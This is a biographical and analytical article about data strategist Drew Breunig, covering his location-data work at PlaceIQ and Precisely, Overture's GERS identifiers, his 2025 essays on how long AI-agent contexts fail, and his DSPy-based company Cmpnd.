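# Drew Breunig: from location data to writing about AI agents

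## His career in location data: PlaceIQ, Precisely and Overture Maps

Drew Breunig is an American data strategist who writes about artificial intelligence. As of late 2026, he is chief executive and cofounder of Cmpnd, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, and an adviser to the Overture Maps Foundation, which publishes free map data. He became known in 2025 for essays on why AI agents fail when developers give them too much text. Before that, he spent years working with location data, much of it for advertisers.

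A few terms recur throughout his work. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text that a user supplies. Its context is all the text it receives for one answer: instructions, documents, descriptions of tools and the history of the exchange. An agent is an LLM running in a loop, calling tools such as a web search, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and manages its context. In Chroma's 2025 interview *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering*, Breunig recounted building the same small research agent six ways and finding much the same loop each time. The harness sends a prompt, looks for a tool call in the reply, runs the tool and sends the result back, until the model signals that it has finished.

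### From branding to data

Breunig started out in advertising. Yirifi's *Drew Breunig*, a third-party copy of his professional profile, lists Charles Schwab, Electronic Arts, Diageo and Clorox among the companies he designed branding and media strategies for. He confirmed the Electronic Arts work in the Chroma interview, where he recalled that people in the video game industry had bonuses that depended on review scores.

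He then joined PlaceIQ, a company that sold insights from mobile phone locations. According to Yirifi, he became executive vice president for strategy there in June 2019, though he may have joined the company earlier. In February 2014, he also released an iPhone app called Reporter with Nicholas Felton and Friends of the Web. The app occasionally asks users questions about what they are doing and charts their answers, according to FlowingData's *Reporter app for self-discovery through data* (2014).

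Precisely, which sells software for keeping company data accurate and consistent, announced on 19 January 2022 that it would buy PlaceIQ, according to destinationCRM's *Precisely Acquires PlaceIQ* (2022). The companies did not disclose the price. Breunig became Precisely's vice president for strategy that February, according to Yirifi, and later led its work with Overture. Precisely announced its Overture membership on 31 August 2023, the date on Sensors and Systems' *Precisely Joins the Overture Maps Foundation* (2023). Breunig estimates that he became involved some months earlier, around the start of that year.

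Breunig probably left Precisely between December 2024 and June 2025. He still wrote of his work there in July 2024. In the Chroma interview, released on 10 December 2025, he said he had left a job "within the last year" without naming it, and Precisely is the only employer that fits. The later limit comes from a June 2025 conference talk, which he published as *Why Applications & Pipelines Should Use DSPy* (2025). Introducing himself, he mentioned Precisely only as PlaceIQ's buyer and said he spent a good bit of his time on Overture, but a speaker's introduction is weak evidence that he had left. Yirifi's profile still listed both PlaceIQ and Precisely as current jobs in mid-2026, so it doesn't help date his departure.

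Breunig's biographies list the same employers but describe his work differently. In an older one on his website, which still refers to Precisely in the present tense, he writes that he ran "strategy, data science, and strategic client projects" at PlaceIQ. His biography at the publisher O'Reilly has "data science, product, and major client projects". QCon SF's *Drew Breunig*, a speaker page for a software conference, had shortened this to leading data science and product by November 2026. The versions for more technical audiences leave out "strategy", a word in both of his job titles. None of the biographies lists an engineering job. He does write software, including StepList, an app for managing routines, but he came to AI engineering from running data teams and explaining products to customers.

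### How PlaceIQ turned phones into audiences

PlaceIQ got its data from mobile advertising. When an app has space to fill, it sends out a request for an advertisement, which often includes the phone's latitude and longitude and a persistent identifier, such as the one Apple assigns to each iPhone for advertising. The identifier lets a company recognise the same phone across requests. According to AdExchanger's *PlaceIQ Dives Deeper Into Location-Based Ad Targeting With New Tools*, PlaceIQ combined these location records with census, demographic and social data to build audience profiles. It could tell that a phone was inside a particular store in a shopping mall, but not on which floor or in which aisle. Its chief executive, Duncan McCall, said that 15 to 20 data scientists did this work, which he called "social anthropology".

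PlaceIQ used the profiles to group phones into segments that an advertiser could pay to reach. The Markup's *There's a Multibillion-Dollar Market for Your Phone's Location Data* (2021) quotes two of PlaceIQ's examples: people who regularly visit the advertiser's stores, and people who regularly visit a competitor's.

PlaceIQ also measured a "place visit rate", the percentage of people who received a retailer's banner and whose phones later appeared at its store. The rate alone could not show that the advertisement brought anyone in, since some of those people would have come anyway. An advertiser would need to compare it with the rate for similar people who never saw the banner. PlaceIQ also had less to work with at small businesses. McCall told AdExchanger that it was easier to work out where a Walmart's customers had been before their visit than where a Des Moines bakery's had been, because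 too few phones would show up at the bakery.

PlaceIQ kept adding data sources after the sale, announcing in May 2022 that it would include data from internet-connected cars and from credit and debit card purchases (PlaceIQ, 2022). Precisely now sells more than 1,200 audience segments under its own name, and markets the visit data to firms that want to choose sites for new shops or predict retailers' quarterly sales.

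### Privacy objections and the company's answers

PlaceIQ's data became part of a public dispute in 2016. Clear Channel Outdoor, a billboard company, had launched Radar, a service that told advertisers whether people who passed a billboard later visited their stores. MediaPost's *Clear Channel Faces New Questions Over 'Spying Billboards'* reported that Radar used data from AT&T, Placed and PlaceIQ. Senator Al Franken complained that Clear Channel's privacy policy left consumers "largely in the dark". Senator Chuck Schumer asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. In his letter, printed in *Schumer Reveals*, a release from his office, he objected that passers-by had neither proper notice nor a chance to opt out. Clear Channel answered that it bought only anonymous, aggregated reports, and that its suppliers either obtained consent or let people opt out.

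The word "anonymous" was the weak point in that answer. Jessica Rich, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, had written shortly before that the agency treats data as personally identifiable when someone can reasonably link it to a device, and that persistent device identifiers often meet this test. Clear Channel's reports may well have passed as anonymous if they held only totals, but the ad requests from which PlaceIQ built its profiles contained these identifiers. Removing names from location records doesn't protect people much either, because a phone's locations at night and during working hours point to its owner. In 2018, journalists at *The New York Times* identified and contacted people in one company's supposedly anonymous records, as Dobush (2018) reported in *'Anonymous' Smartphone Location Data Isn't so Anonymous, Finds NYT Investigation*. This is evidence about the type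 of data PlaceIQ handled, not about PlaceIQ's own conduct.

Consent was also a problem. Serge Egelman, a privacy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Markup that people who share their location with an app to find something nearby have no guarantee that the data will be used only for that purpose. The Markup asked 47 location-data companies where their data came from. PlaceIQ, which had registered as a data broker in California, did not respond. Oracle, another of the 47, named PlaceIQ as one of its suppliers, so a person's location data could pass through several companies they had never heard of.

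PlaceIQ's most concrete response came in June 2022, after the sale to Precisely, when it joined Cuebiq and Foursquare in adopting stricter standards from the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. The NAI (2022) standards forbid the use or sale of precise location data from sensitive places, including places of worship, military bases, and clinics that provide sensitive care. They also bar signatories from passing such data to police or security agencies without a legally binding request. McCall said that PlaceIQ had left out sensitive places "from day one". The commitment was voluntary, but the NAI can enforce it and the FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise. The standards do not restrict the trade in other location data, though a home address is enough to identify most people.

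PlaceIQ is more candid in its current privacy notice, the October 2025 version, than Clear Channel was in its assurances. PlaceIQ states that it sells and licenses data, including personal data, to customers. People may have the right to opt out of the sale, depending on where they live. To process an opt-out, PlaceIQ may need the phone's advertising identifier. According to the notice, Apple's system gives iPhone users no way to look up theirs without installing another app.

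Breunig ran data science at the company, so he shared responsibility for this work, although McCall spoke about it publicly. In the Chroma interview, Breunig said that while working in advertising technology he had seen companies use data to raise engagement more often than to satisfy users, and he worried that they would use chatbots' memory features the same way.

### A standard for places

At Overture he worked on a different use of location data, mapping things like shops and roads, which doesn't require tracking phones. Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom founded Overture in 2022 to pool map data that each would otherwise have to build alone. Every month it releases free datasets of places, buildings, roads, addresses and boundaries. Breunig focused on the Global Entity Reference System (GERS), which gives each of these things a stable identifier.

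Breunig made the case for GERS in July 2024, just after most of Overture's datasets had left beta. His essay on standardizing place, *Why I'm Excited for Overture's GERS*, starts by distinguishing location from place. A location is a point, which coordinates describe well, while a place is something people have marked out and named, such as a school or a city. Most questions are about places, but people ask them in coordinates because databases have had no common way to refer to a place.

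He argues that any standard needs a source of truth, meaning an agreed reference point; a mechanism for spreading that truth; and a format for expressing a position relative to it. One example is WGS 84, the coordinate system that GPS uses. He takes its source of truth to be the point where the prime meridian crosses the equator, which is a simplification, since geodesists define the system from the Earth's centre of mass. Satellites, antennas and mapping software spread it, and a pair of numbers expresses a position relative to it. For clock time, Coordinated Universal Time is the reference, the Network Time Protocol carries it to computers, and Unix time, a count of seconds since the start of 1970, is the format in which they store it.

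For places, the source of truth has to be far larger, because no single point can serve as a benchmark for every shop and street. It has to be a dataset that contains them all, is open to everyone and is easy to query. Breunig admires OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world, but finds it insufficient for this purpose. He thinks its contributors do everything in service of the finished map. Its full data files are unwieldy without specialist software, and its free-form tags suit collaborative mapping better than analysis. Overture's main product is the data, which analysts can query in cloud storage without downloading all of it. His complaint is more about how OpenStreetMap's data is packaged than about what its volunteers know, and he concedes that some projects are already making the data easier to analyse.

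GERS supplies the format. Each identifier is a string of 32 characters that contains no coordinates and simply points to an entry in Overture's data. Two organisations that attach the same identifier to their records can combine them with a column join, the basic database operation that matches rows sharing a value. Suppose that Overture's table of places includes these rows, with invented names and shortened identifiers:

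| GERS identifier | Name | Type |
|---|---|---|
| a41f…07 | Harbor Noodle House | restaurant |
| 9c2e…b3 | Park Street Books | bookshop |

A county health department holds another table:

| GERS identifier | Last inspection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a41f…07 | 12 March | 92 |
| 5d70…1a | 3 April | 88 |

Joining them on the identifier yields one combined row: Harbor Noodle House, restaurant, 12 March, 92. Nobody has to compare spellings or check whether two points on a map are close enough to be the same building. Breunig's point is that a spreadsheet user could do this and plot the result as a bar chart. He thinks that specialists in geographic information systems (GIS) forget how many people struggle to read maps, and that column joins would open their data to the many organisations with no such specialist. Some questions will still need geometry, such as which restaurants are within a mile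 of a school, but he says only that a map is unnecessary most of the time.

The example leaves out the hard part, which is getting the identifiers into the health department's table. Someone has to decide that the department's "Harbor Noodle" and Overture's "Harbor Noodle House" are the same restaurant. This work is called conflation, and it means deciding which records in different datasets describe the same real place and merging them. Places also change. When a restaurant gets a new owner and a new name, someone must judge whether it is still the same entity. People still have to make these decisions with GERS, but they can make them once and share the result. At present, each organisation repeats them for every dataset it buys.

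### What came of GERS

GERS reached general availability in June 2025, when its identifiers also changed format. The change was awkward for a system meant to provide stable identifiers, but less disruptive than it would be after wide adoption. Breunig said in his conference talk that nearly 40 organisations, including Uber and the mapping software company Esri, had joined the four founders by that month.

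The clearest example of his idea in use comes from Precisely, his former employer. Precisely built tables linking its own permanent address identifiers to GERS identifiers. The Overture Maps Foundation reports that this removed the complex spatial matching that customers otherwise face, which Overture calls the "conflation tax". In April 2026 Precisely presented the method at the Overture Summit (2026). So joining by identifier does work in commercial use, as he had said it would. But Precisely is an Overture member with a product to sell and decades of expertise in map data, and Uber and Esri also have specialists. A list of members cannot confirm his larger forecast that a standard for places would make the geospatial market "much, much bigger" by bringing in organisations without such expertise.

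Breunig's own example from June 2025 suggests that much work remained. To demonstrate conflation, he set out to match restaurant inspection records from Alameda County, where he lives, to Overture's places. The two datasets shared no identifier, so he relied on names and addresses. He labelled more than 1,000 pairs by hand as match or miss and had a small language model learn the task from them.

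## How he came to write about AI, and the 2025 essays on long contexts

### Training data in 2016

Breunig's *The Business Implications of Machine Learning* appeared in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Machine learning then mostly meant recognition. Programs trained on photographs or recordings that people had labelled could identify the same faces or words in new ones. Breunig wrote that a company building such a system needed hardware, software and training data, meaning the labelled examples. It could rent the hardware, and the software was mostly free, but the data was scarce because a good model needed more examples than any company could afford to pay people to label.

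He expected companies to get the labels from their users instead, through what he called "reciprocal data applications". His main example was Facebook Photos, which drew a frame around each face in an uploaded picture and prompted the user to name the person. Users did so because they wanted their friends to see the photo. The labelled faces let Facebook suggest tags more accurately, so people tagged more. Breunig thought the value of such an application depended on how many people used it, how long they spent on it and how accurate their labels were. Start-ups couldn't beat Facebook on audience or time, so he advised them to collect data that Facebook couldn't.

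From this he forecast that Google and Facebook would pull further ahead, that cheap connected devices would spread and that the computing power of consumer devices would stagnate. He reasoned that the heavy work of training happened in data centres, while comparing a new phrase with a finished model took little computing. Companies that wanted data would therefore rather put microphones in many cheap devices than build powerful ones. His favourite example was the Pebble Core, a $69 gadget with two buttons, a headphone jack and Amazon's Alexa assistant.

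Google and Facebook did remain among the leading AI developers, and voice assistants spread to speakers, televisions and cars. But companies needed users' labels less than he thought. LLMs learn mostly from text that people have already written for other reasons, so OpenAI could train them before it had a mass-market product. Device computing power didn't stagnate either. Breunig told Chroma that he used to download new models to run on his own machine. In the same interview, he said the 2016 essay got "a couple things" wrong, and brought up the Pebble. The transcript is garbled at that point, but he seems to have remembered expecting more computing on the device itself, when the essay had predicted the opposite.

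### Between the hype and the papers

Breunig told Chroma that he writes to organise his thoughts, keep a searchable record and attract people who argue with him, which improves his positions. He also writes about AI because he was frustrated with what he was reading. Around 2022 he argued with senior product and business leaders who believed that GPT-5 would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. He thought that such people judged AI by its demonstrations, which are easy to make impressive, and that getting a product to work reliably is hard. He found the research papers more interesting, but there were too many and most people couldn't read them. He set out to write about AI "as normal technology", explaining how it works and what people use it for.

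On 18 October 2024, Breunig published *The 3 AI Use Cases*, which sorts AI products into gods, interns and cogs. Gods are autonomous systems that replace people. He thought they would require research breakthroughs and billions of dollars, and that most of his readers would encounter them only as hype. Interns do the tedious part of an expert's work, as GitHub Copilot did for programmers. He borrowed the term "intern" from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about LLMs. Cogs perform one narrow task without supervision, usually inside a data pipeline. His example was a small model that helped him match map records.

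The main difference between interns and cogs is that an expert reviews an intern's work and nobody checks a cog's. A cog therefore has to be reliable, while an intern can make many mistakes. Breunig thought interns delivered most of the value at the time, while most corporate teams were building cogs. Willison (2024), linking to *The 3 AI Use Cases* two days later, called gods "still effectively science fiction".

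The boundary between interns and gods soon blurred. In the Chroma interview, 14 months after the post, the host Jeff Huber said he had used a coding agent to build a Mac application of probably more than 50,000 lines without reading any of the code. He tried the application, reported what was broken and let the agent fix it. Breunig answered that rereading code might soon seem quaint. Huber's agent did an intern's work without the expert review that had defined the category.

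### How the essay on long contexts came about

In 2024, the largest context windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million. Breunig (2026) recalled in *The State of Context Engineering* that many developers concluded they could now put everything into the prompt and would no longer need retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG software searches a collection for relevant documents and adds only those to the context.

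Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gave him a reason to doubt this. Its appendix described how the model had played the video game Pokémon, including details of the prompts, the harness and what went wrong. Breunig told Chroma that AI companies rarely publish such details. He said one line started him thinking about context: whenever the agent went over 200,000 tokens, "it all kind of went south".

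In the passage he had quoted six months earlier, Google's researchers gave a lower figure, writing that the agent tended to repeat past actions as its context "grew significantly beyond 100k tokens". The quoted figure is more reliable than his memory. The researchers called the observation anecdotal, since it came from one agent playing one game. Breunig's follow-up essay left out that caution and treated 100,000 tokens as the general point at which a context becomes distracting.

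Breunig published *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, better known as "How Long Contexts Fail", on 22 June 2025. He told Chroma that he thought it was unusually strong but that hardly anyone noticed it at first. He also recalled telling Chris Potts, a professor at Stanford, how hard it was to make realistic arguments about AI to people who were excited about it. Potts replied that Breunig could "just wait for Karpathy to say it in a couple months", referring to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with a very large following.

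Karpathy then endorsed the phrase "context engineering", which means choosing and arranging what goes into a model's context so that the model does a task reliably. Developers looked for something to read about it, and Willison was among those who pointed them to Breunig. Breunig published his follow-up on 26 June, and Willison linked to it on his blog on 29 June, so the quiet spell had lasted about a week. Breunig estimated that half of the feedback came from people using coding agents rather than people building AI products. They told him the essays had helped them see what was wrong with their own contexts.

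Breunig did not start the trend for the term "context engineering". Willison, posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw, wrote that the essays were unrelated to the buzzword and had appeared at the same time by coincidence. The texts support this, since the combined version that O'Reilly later reprinted uses "context management" and never "context engineering". Breunig has since credited Karpathy with popularising the term, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Drew Breunig*, a third-party summary of his posts. AI companies soon took up the term. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* described it as having recently come to prominence.

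### Four ways a context fails

**Context poisoning** occurs when an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring to it. Google's Gemini, playing Pokémon, kept its goals and a summary of the game in its context. When a mistake got into either, Gemini could spend a long time on a goal it could never reach. In an example from Breunig's October 2026 talk, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink, lemonade in the 1996 version and tea in the 2004 remake. Gemini was playing by the older rules, but it spent "many, many hours" trying to find the tea or give it to the guard. The idea presumably came from text about the remake in its training data, and then stayed in the context. Breunig gave no figure for how often such errors occur.

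**Context distraction** occurs when the context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily and neglects what it learned in training. Breunig cited the Gemini agent's repeated moves and a study by the data company Databricks. The study found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, began to fall at around 32,000 tokens, and that smaller models declined earlier. He thought very large context windows were still good for summarising text and looking up facts.

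Chroma's *Context Rot*, a test of 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, suggests that the problem is broader. The models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a search database to AI developers, so it benefits when they become wary of long contexts.

**Context confusion** occurs when a model uses irrelevant material in its context and gives a worse answer. Tool descriptions are a common source, because the harness includes them whether or not the task needs them. Breunig cited a test in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed when given descriptions of 46 tools but succeeded when given 19. All 46 fitted easily into its 16,000-token window, so lack of space was not the problem. Breunig acknowledged that larger models were getting better at ignoring irrelevant text. By 2026, he was also using the term for cases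 where chatbots carry assumptions about a user from one conversation into another. He keeps the memory feature turned off for this reason.

**Context clash** is a conflict between different parts of the context. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce gave models benchmark questions in pieces over several messages, as people often do in a chat. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the score of OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models tried to answer before they had all the information. Their wrong attempts stayed in the conversation, and the models still relied on them after the remaining details arrived.

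These categories overlap. Breunig discussed the Microsoft and Salesforce result under context clash, but gave "context confusion" as its explanation. The result also fits his definition of poisoning, since the model keeps returning to an earlier error. The four names are therefore more useful as a checklist for debugging an agent than as a list of separate causes.

### Six remedies

Breunig's *How to Fix Your Context* (2025) lists six ways to prevent or repair these failures. The combined version gives results for four of them.

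| Remedy | What the developer does | Result Breunig cited |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | Adds only documents relevant to the question | None |
| Tool loadout | Includes only the tools a task needs | Up to three times better tool selection with the model DeepSeek-v3 |
| Context quarantine | Splits a job among agents with separate contexts | A 90.2% improvement over a single agent in Anthropic's internal research test |
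| Context pruning | Removes irrelevant text | 95% of a Wikipedia article cut, leaving the part that answered his question |
| Context summarisation | Replaces a long history with a short account of it | None |
| Context offloading | Keeps notes outside the context | Up to 54% improvement on a benchmark for specialised agents |

The evidence varies in quality. The pruning result comes from one trial on one article. The results for quarantine and offloading come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the offloading example, a tool called "think" that lets the model write down its reasoning partway through a task, may not be offloading. Breunig described it as a scratchpad that keeps notes out of the context, but in an ordinary agent loop, whatever a model writes in a tool call stays in the history unless the harness removes it. The tool may help because it gives the model room to reason,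 not because it shortens the context.

Breunig warned that summarisation is easy to do but hard to do well, because the developer has to decide which details the agent will need later. He suggested storing the instructions, goals, documents and history separately and having the harness assemble them into a prompt before each call. The harness can then shorten the history without losing the instructions.

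### What later work adds

The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models perform. Recent research supports part of Breunig's account and changes part of it.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) examines a problem close to context clash. Programmers often keep a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. If they change the code but forget to update the file, the file no longer matches the code. Assunção took three outdated instructions from real projects and had agents attempt 22 maintenance tasks with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. Across 732 runs with two models, the agents followed outdated instructions that were relevant to their task, sometimes even when the correct information was available elsewhere.

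But they generally recovered. When the file gave an outdated command for running tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct command, an increase of a third. Assunção detected no difference in the other cases. The Microsoft and Salesforce researchers had written in 2025 that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". Newer models may be better at recovering, and coding agents, unlike chatbots, can see that something is wrong when a command fails. None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

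*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail the repetition that Breunig called distraction. LLMs are known to continue a pattern when a prompt shows them a few worked examples. An agent's history consists largely of its own earlier responses, and the model can treat these as examples to imitate. The researchers found that models attended strongly to their previous responses, attention being the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it writes. They called this conversational inertia. A longer history gives the agent more information about its surroundings, but also more of its own behaviour to copy.

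This changes one part of Breunig's account. He wrote that a distracted model neglects what it learned in training, but training is also where models learn to imitate examples. It also suggests that what a context contains matters as well as its length, since a long document gives an agent less of its own behaviour to copy than a long record of its past actions does. Breunig wrote about a similar subject in a 2026 post, "Context Inertia: When Agents Won't Let Go".

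He still uses the four categories. In his November 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco, *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures* (2026), he planned to break a simple bug-fixing agent in all four ways and then repair it, according to the talk's description. The description also introduced "prompt debt", the one-line fixes and increasingly stern instructions that build up in a prompt as developers patch individual problems. They make the prompt brittle and fit it too closely to an ageing model.

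When Breunig first discussed a book with O'Reilly in June 2025, the publisher asked how he knew it wouldn't be obsolete within weeks. He replied that he didn't know, but that giving clear and consistent instructions would always be difficult, whether to AI or to people. This could remain true even if models stopped losing accuracy in long contexts. But much of the advice in his 2025 essays, such as when to summarise a history or how many tools to include, depends on weaknesses that better models may not have.

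The book had not come out by late October 2026, when Breunig said in a talk that it would appear "in a bit". He called it *The Context Engineering Handbook*, while QCon San Francisco listed it as the *Context Management Handbook*. Although he said in the talk "I have a book coming out", he writes on his website that he is editing it, and QCon also calls him its editor, so other people may be writing some or all of it.

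## DSPy, the company Cmpnd and his conference talks

### Two records for one restaurant

Alameda County's inspection records list a "Restaurant Los Arcos" at 3359 Foothill Boulevard in Oakland. Overture's map data has a "Los Arcos Taqueria" at the same address. A person can see that these are probably the same business, but a program that looks for identical names will miss the match, and one that matches by address alone will merge different shops in the same building.

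Breunig first wrote about this conflation problem in September 2024. In *An Intro to Matching Place Data on Your Laptop* (Breunig, 2024), he tried to match 2,954 inspected food businesses with 56,007 Overture places. Checking every possible pair would have taken about 165 million comparisons, so he used a grid system called H3 to divide the map into tiles of roughly five square kilometres and compared only records in the same tile. This could miss a restaurant's match if it was just across a tile's edge, but he thought the method worked well enough for most places.

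Within the tiles, 31% of the businesses had a place with exactly the same name, though some of these matches were wrong, such as two Subway branches on different streets. He then scored how similar the names and addresses were in spelling and added rules for awkward cases, which raised the share of businesses matched to 68%. Even so, "Bernal Arco" was closer in spelling to "Bernal Dental Care" than to "Arco", the correct match.

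Next he tried embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Breunig joined each business's name and address into one line, computed its embedding and looked for the most similar embedding among nearby places. This matched 71% of the businesses with a single rule, including Los Arcos and Bernal Arco. But computing the embeddings for Overture's places took almost 20 minutes, while his most complicated spelling query took 0.4 seconds.

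He eventually combined the two. The spelling rules matched 2,254 businesses, and embeddings matched 81 of those left over, bringing the share of businesses matched to 79%. He had no labelled answers, so he checked whether the matches were correct by reading through them.

### Letting a model write the prompt

An LLM can also judge the doubtful pairs, but then someone has to write and maintain its prompt. Breunig addressed this in his talk "Let the LLM Write the Prompts" at Databricks' Data + AI Summit in June 2025. He had marked up a long prompt that OpenAI published for a coding benchmark and found that only 1% of it stated the task, while 32% was formatting instructions. He wanted developers to define the task and leave the rest to DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford in December 2022, according to its website.

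The developer starts by declaring the task's inputs and outputs in what DSPy calls a signature. The inputs in Breunig's program were two places, each with a name and an address, and the outputs were a yes or no for whether they matched and a confidence of low, medium or high. DSPy turns the signature into a prompt, sends it to the model and converts the reply into the declared outputs. The developer can also choose a strategy, such as asking the model to reason step by step before it answers.

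The next step is to collect labelled examples. Breunig wrote a query that found nearby records with similar names and addresses, and had a coding agent build a small web page to display them. He pressed T or F for each pair. Preparing and labelling more than 1,000 pairs took him about an hour.

DSPy also needs a way to score answers, called a metric. His simply checked whether the model's answer agreed with his label. With the signature, examples and metric in place, he ran an optimizer called MIPROv2, which works in three stages:

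1. It runs the program on the labelled data to collect sample runs.
2. It asks an LLM to describe the program and write many candidate instructions for it.
3. It tests the candidates on small batches, combines the best instructions and examples, and tests again until one version wins.

In *Let the LLM Write the Prompts*, Willison noted that GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions for Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Breunig's original instruction was one sentence. After about a dozen minutes of optimization, it had become a paragraph about abbreviations, accents and transliteration. The full prompt was about 700 tokens long and also contained sample matches. Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 82%. Breunig repeated the optimization with two larger models in less than an hour, reaching 91% with Llama 3.2 1B and 95% with Phi-4-Mini.

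These figures are hard to interpret because Breunig didn't report what share of the pairs were true matches, or whether he tested the final prompt on pairs the optimizer had never used. If about 60% were matches, always answering yes would have scored about as well as Qwen did at first. If the optimizer had already used the test pairs, 82% probably overstates how well the prompt would do on new ones. The winning prompt also has an odd instruction to answer no when the names differ significantly, even if the addresses are identical. Applied strictly, it could reject Los Arcos. Breunig thinks developers should judge a prompt by its score and needn't worry about its wording.

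Willison also wrote that Breunig used Qwen to compare 70 million addresses. Breunig's written version of the talk doesn't describe a run of that size. He called the example a "toy" problem and proposed using the LLM as a fallback for uncertain matches, after cheaper methods had handled the easy ones. The number probably comes from Overture's places dataset, which held more than 72 million entries in January 2026, according to *72M Points of Interest* (2026). His QCon SF biography says he applies DSPy to geospatial problems "at production scale", but gives no figures.

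### Why he wants developers to split tasks

A pipeline like this is called a compound AI system, a term researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, popularised in early 2024. It combines several models with ordinary code, and each handles the part of the job that suits it. In the Chroma interview of December 2025, Breunig said data engineers work this way because they are "at scale from day zero". Processing a terabyte of PDFs with the most expensive model would cost a lot of money or take perhaps a month. The pipeline also has to be reliable from the start, like the unsupervised cogs in his 2024 essay.

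Breunig thought people building agents were right to begin with one prompt and a large model, because a user is there to catch mistakes. But once a product has many users, its builders face the same costs and delays as data engineers, and he wanted them to learn from the engineers' methods.

The main lesson is to break a task into parts that developers can test. Breunig had spoken to someone who didn't know how to evaluate a chatbot inside a messaging app. Grading a whole conversation is difficult, but simple tests can check whether a reply is too long or where the chatbot looked for an answer. If a user asks what they discussed with a friend last week, it should search their messages and never the web. Splitting a task also lets developers use a specialised model for one part. His example was Cognition, a coding company whose agent spent half its time searching code. Cognition trained a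 separate model for the searches, and he recalled that this cut the time by about 40% with no loss of quality.

Jeff Huber, the host, asked whether the "bitter lesson" would apply to this kind of work. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods using more computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. If Sutton is right, a better model may soon make a carefully divided pipeline unnecessary.

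Breunig answered by imagining a "GPT-8", five years away, that could solve any problem. He said developers would still have to consistently describe what they wanted, choose the model's tools and check how it reached a decision. They would split tasks to keep control of their own systems, "not to help the model".

Breunig concedes a lot in this answer, because many developers divide tasks today to deal with models' mistakes, and his hypothetical model no longer makes them. His own experiments point the same way. When he built one research agent six ways, plain calls to a model worked roughly as well as the agent frameworks, which he attributes to AI companies training tool use into their models. He also cited a survey of more than 300 agents in production by Melissa Pan, a Berkeley researcher. In his account, the teams made their agents reliable by simplifying the task and using the largest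 model they could, even if users had to wait up to ten minutes. That supports keeping tasks narrow, but it doesn't show that the teams needed pipelines of several models.

The argument about control is stronger when someone must explain a result, as in compliance work, or when a company processes millions of records and the cost of each call matters. Someone who wants help with an occasional email gains little from a pipeline.

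### Prompt debt

In June 2026, Breunig made a second argument for DSPy in *The Problem is Prompt Debt* (Breunig, 2026). He describes how prompt debt harms a team. New instructions start to break old ones, so the team takes longer to fix errors. Colleagues can't tell why each instruction is there, and these patches to the prompt tie the application to one model.

He blames the imprecision of ordinary language. In one study he cites, Anthropic's Opus declined a clinical question all ten times when the researchers phrased it as a patient would, but answered all ten times when they put the same facts in a doctor's words. He recommends defining what a program should do through tests and metrics, then having software search for the wording.

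As evidence that teams get stuck on old models, he cited a report by the monitoring company Datadog. GPT-4o was still the most-used model in the traffic Datadog observed in March 2026, almost two years after its release. Prompt debt could explain this, but so could teams leaving a working product alone. He also cites a Berkeley-led study, probably Pan's survey, that supports the claim more directly. The study found that companies stay on older models because newer ones break their agents.

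Breunig said in the 2025 talk that DSPy's optimized prompt usually differs from model to model, and that these prompts can be as strange as handwritten ones. He knew of someone whose best prompt for one OpenAI model always ended with "good luck". When a team changes models, it keeps the signature, the examples and the metric, and runs the optimizer again. This requires good examples, and Breunig was amazed at how many teams had none. He suggested starting by labelling a couple of hundred by hand.

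### Cmpnd and Flex

Cmpnd's business is based on the same argument. According to QCon SF, the company helps engineering teams use DSPy to build AI applications as programs, so that the applications can be measured and moved between models. Breunig's cofounder is Isaac Miller, a lead maintainer of DSPy according to AI Engineer's *Isaac Miller*. Tim O'Reilly, the founder of O'Reilly Media, says Breunig is a maintainer too. Cmpnd also funds university research on AI systems and works with Pan.

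So Breunig has a commercial interest in persuading developers to stop writing prompts by hand. He was already recommending DSPy in June 2025, when he introduced himself at the summit without mentioning Cmpnd. Companies with no stake in Cmpnd have also adopted the framework. In *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, Wang and Meyerzon (2026) describe how Dropbox used it for the part of a search product that judges which results are relevant. They warn that without systematic optimization, such judges can cause regressions and runaway costs as models change.

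DSPy is free, and so is Cmpnd's own tool, dspy-cli. AI Engineer's conference website lists no paid product in its company profile, *cmpnd*, which the site last checked in August 2026. Cmpnd may earn its money by helping customers use the free software.

Cmpnd's *dspy-cli* turns a DSPy program into a service that other software can call over the web. In its example, a developer declares a task that takes a blog post and returns a summary. The tool then creates the project files, a test page and a web address where a publishing system can send posts. This saves the developer from writing the surrounding code but doesn't improve the summaries.

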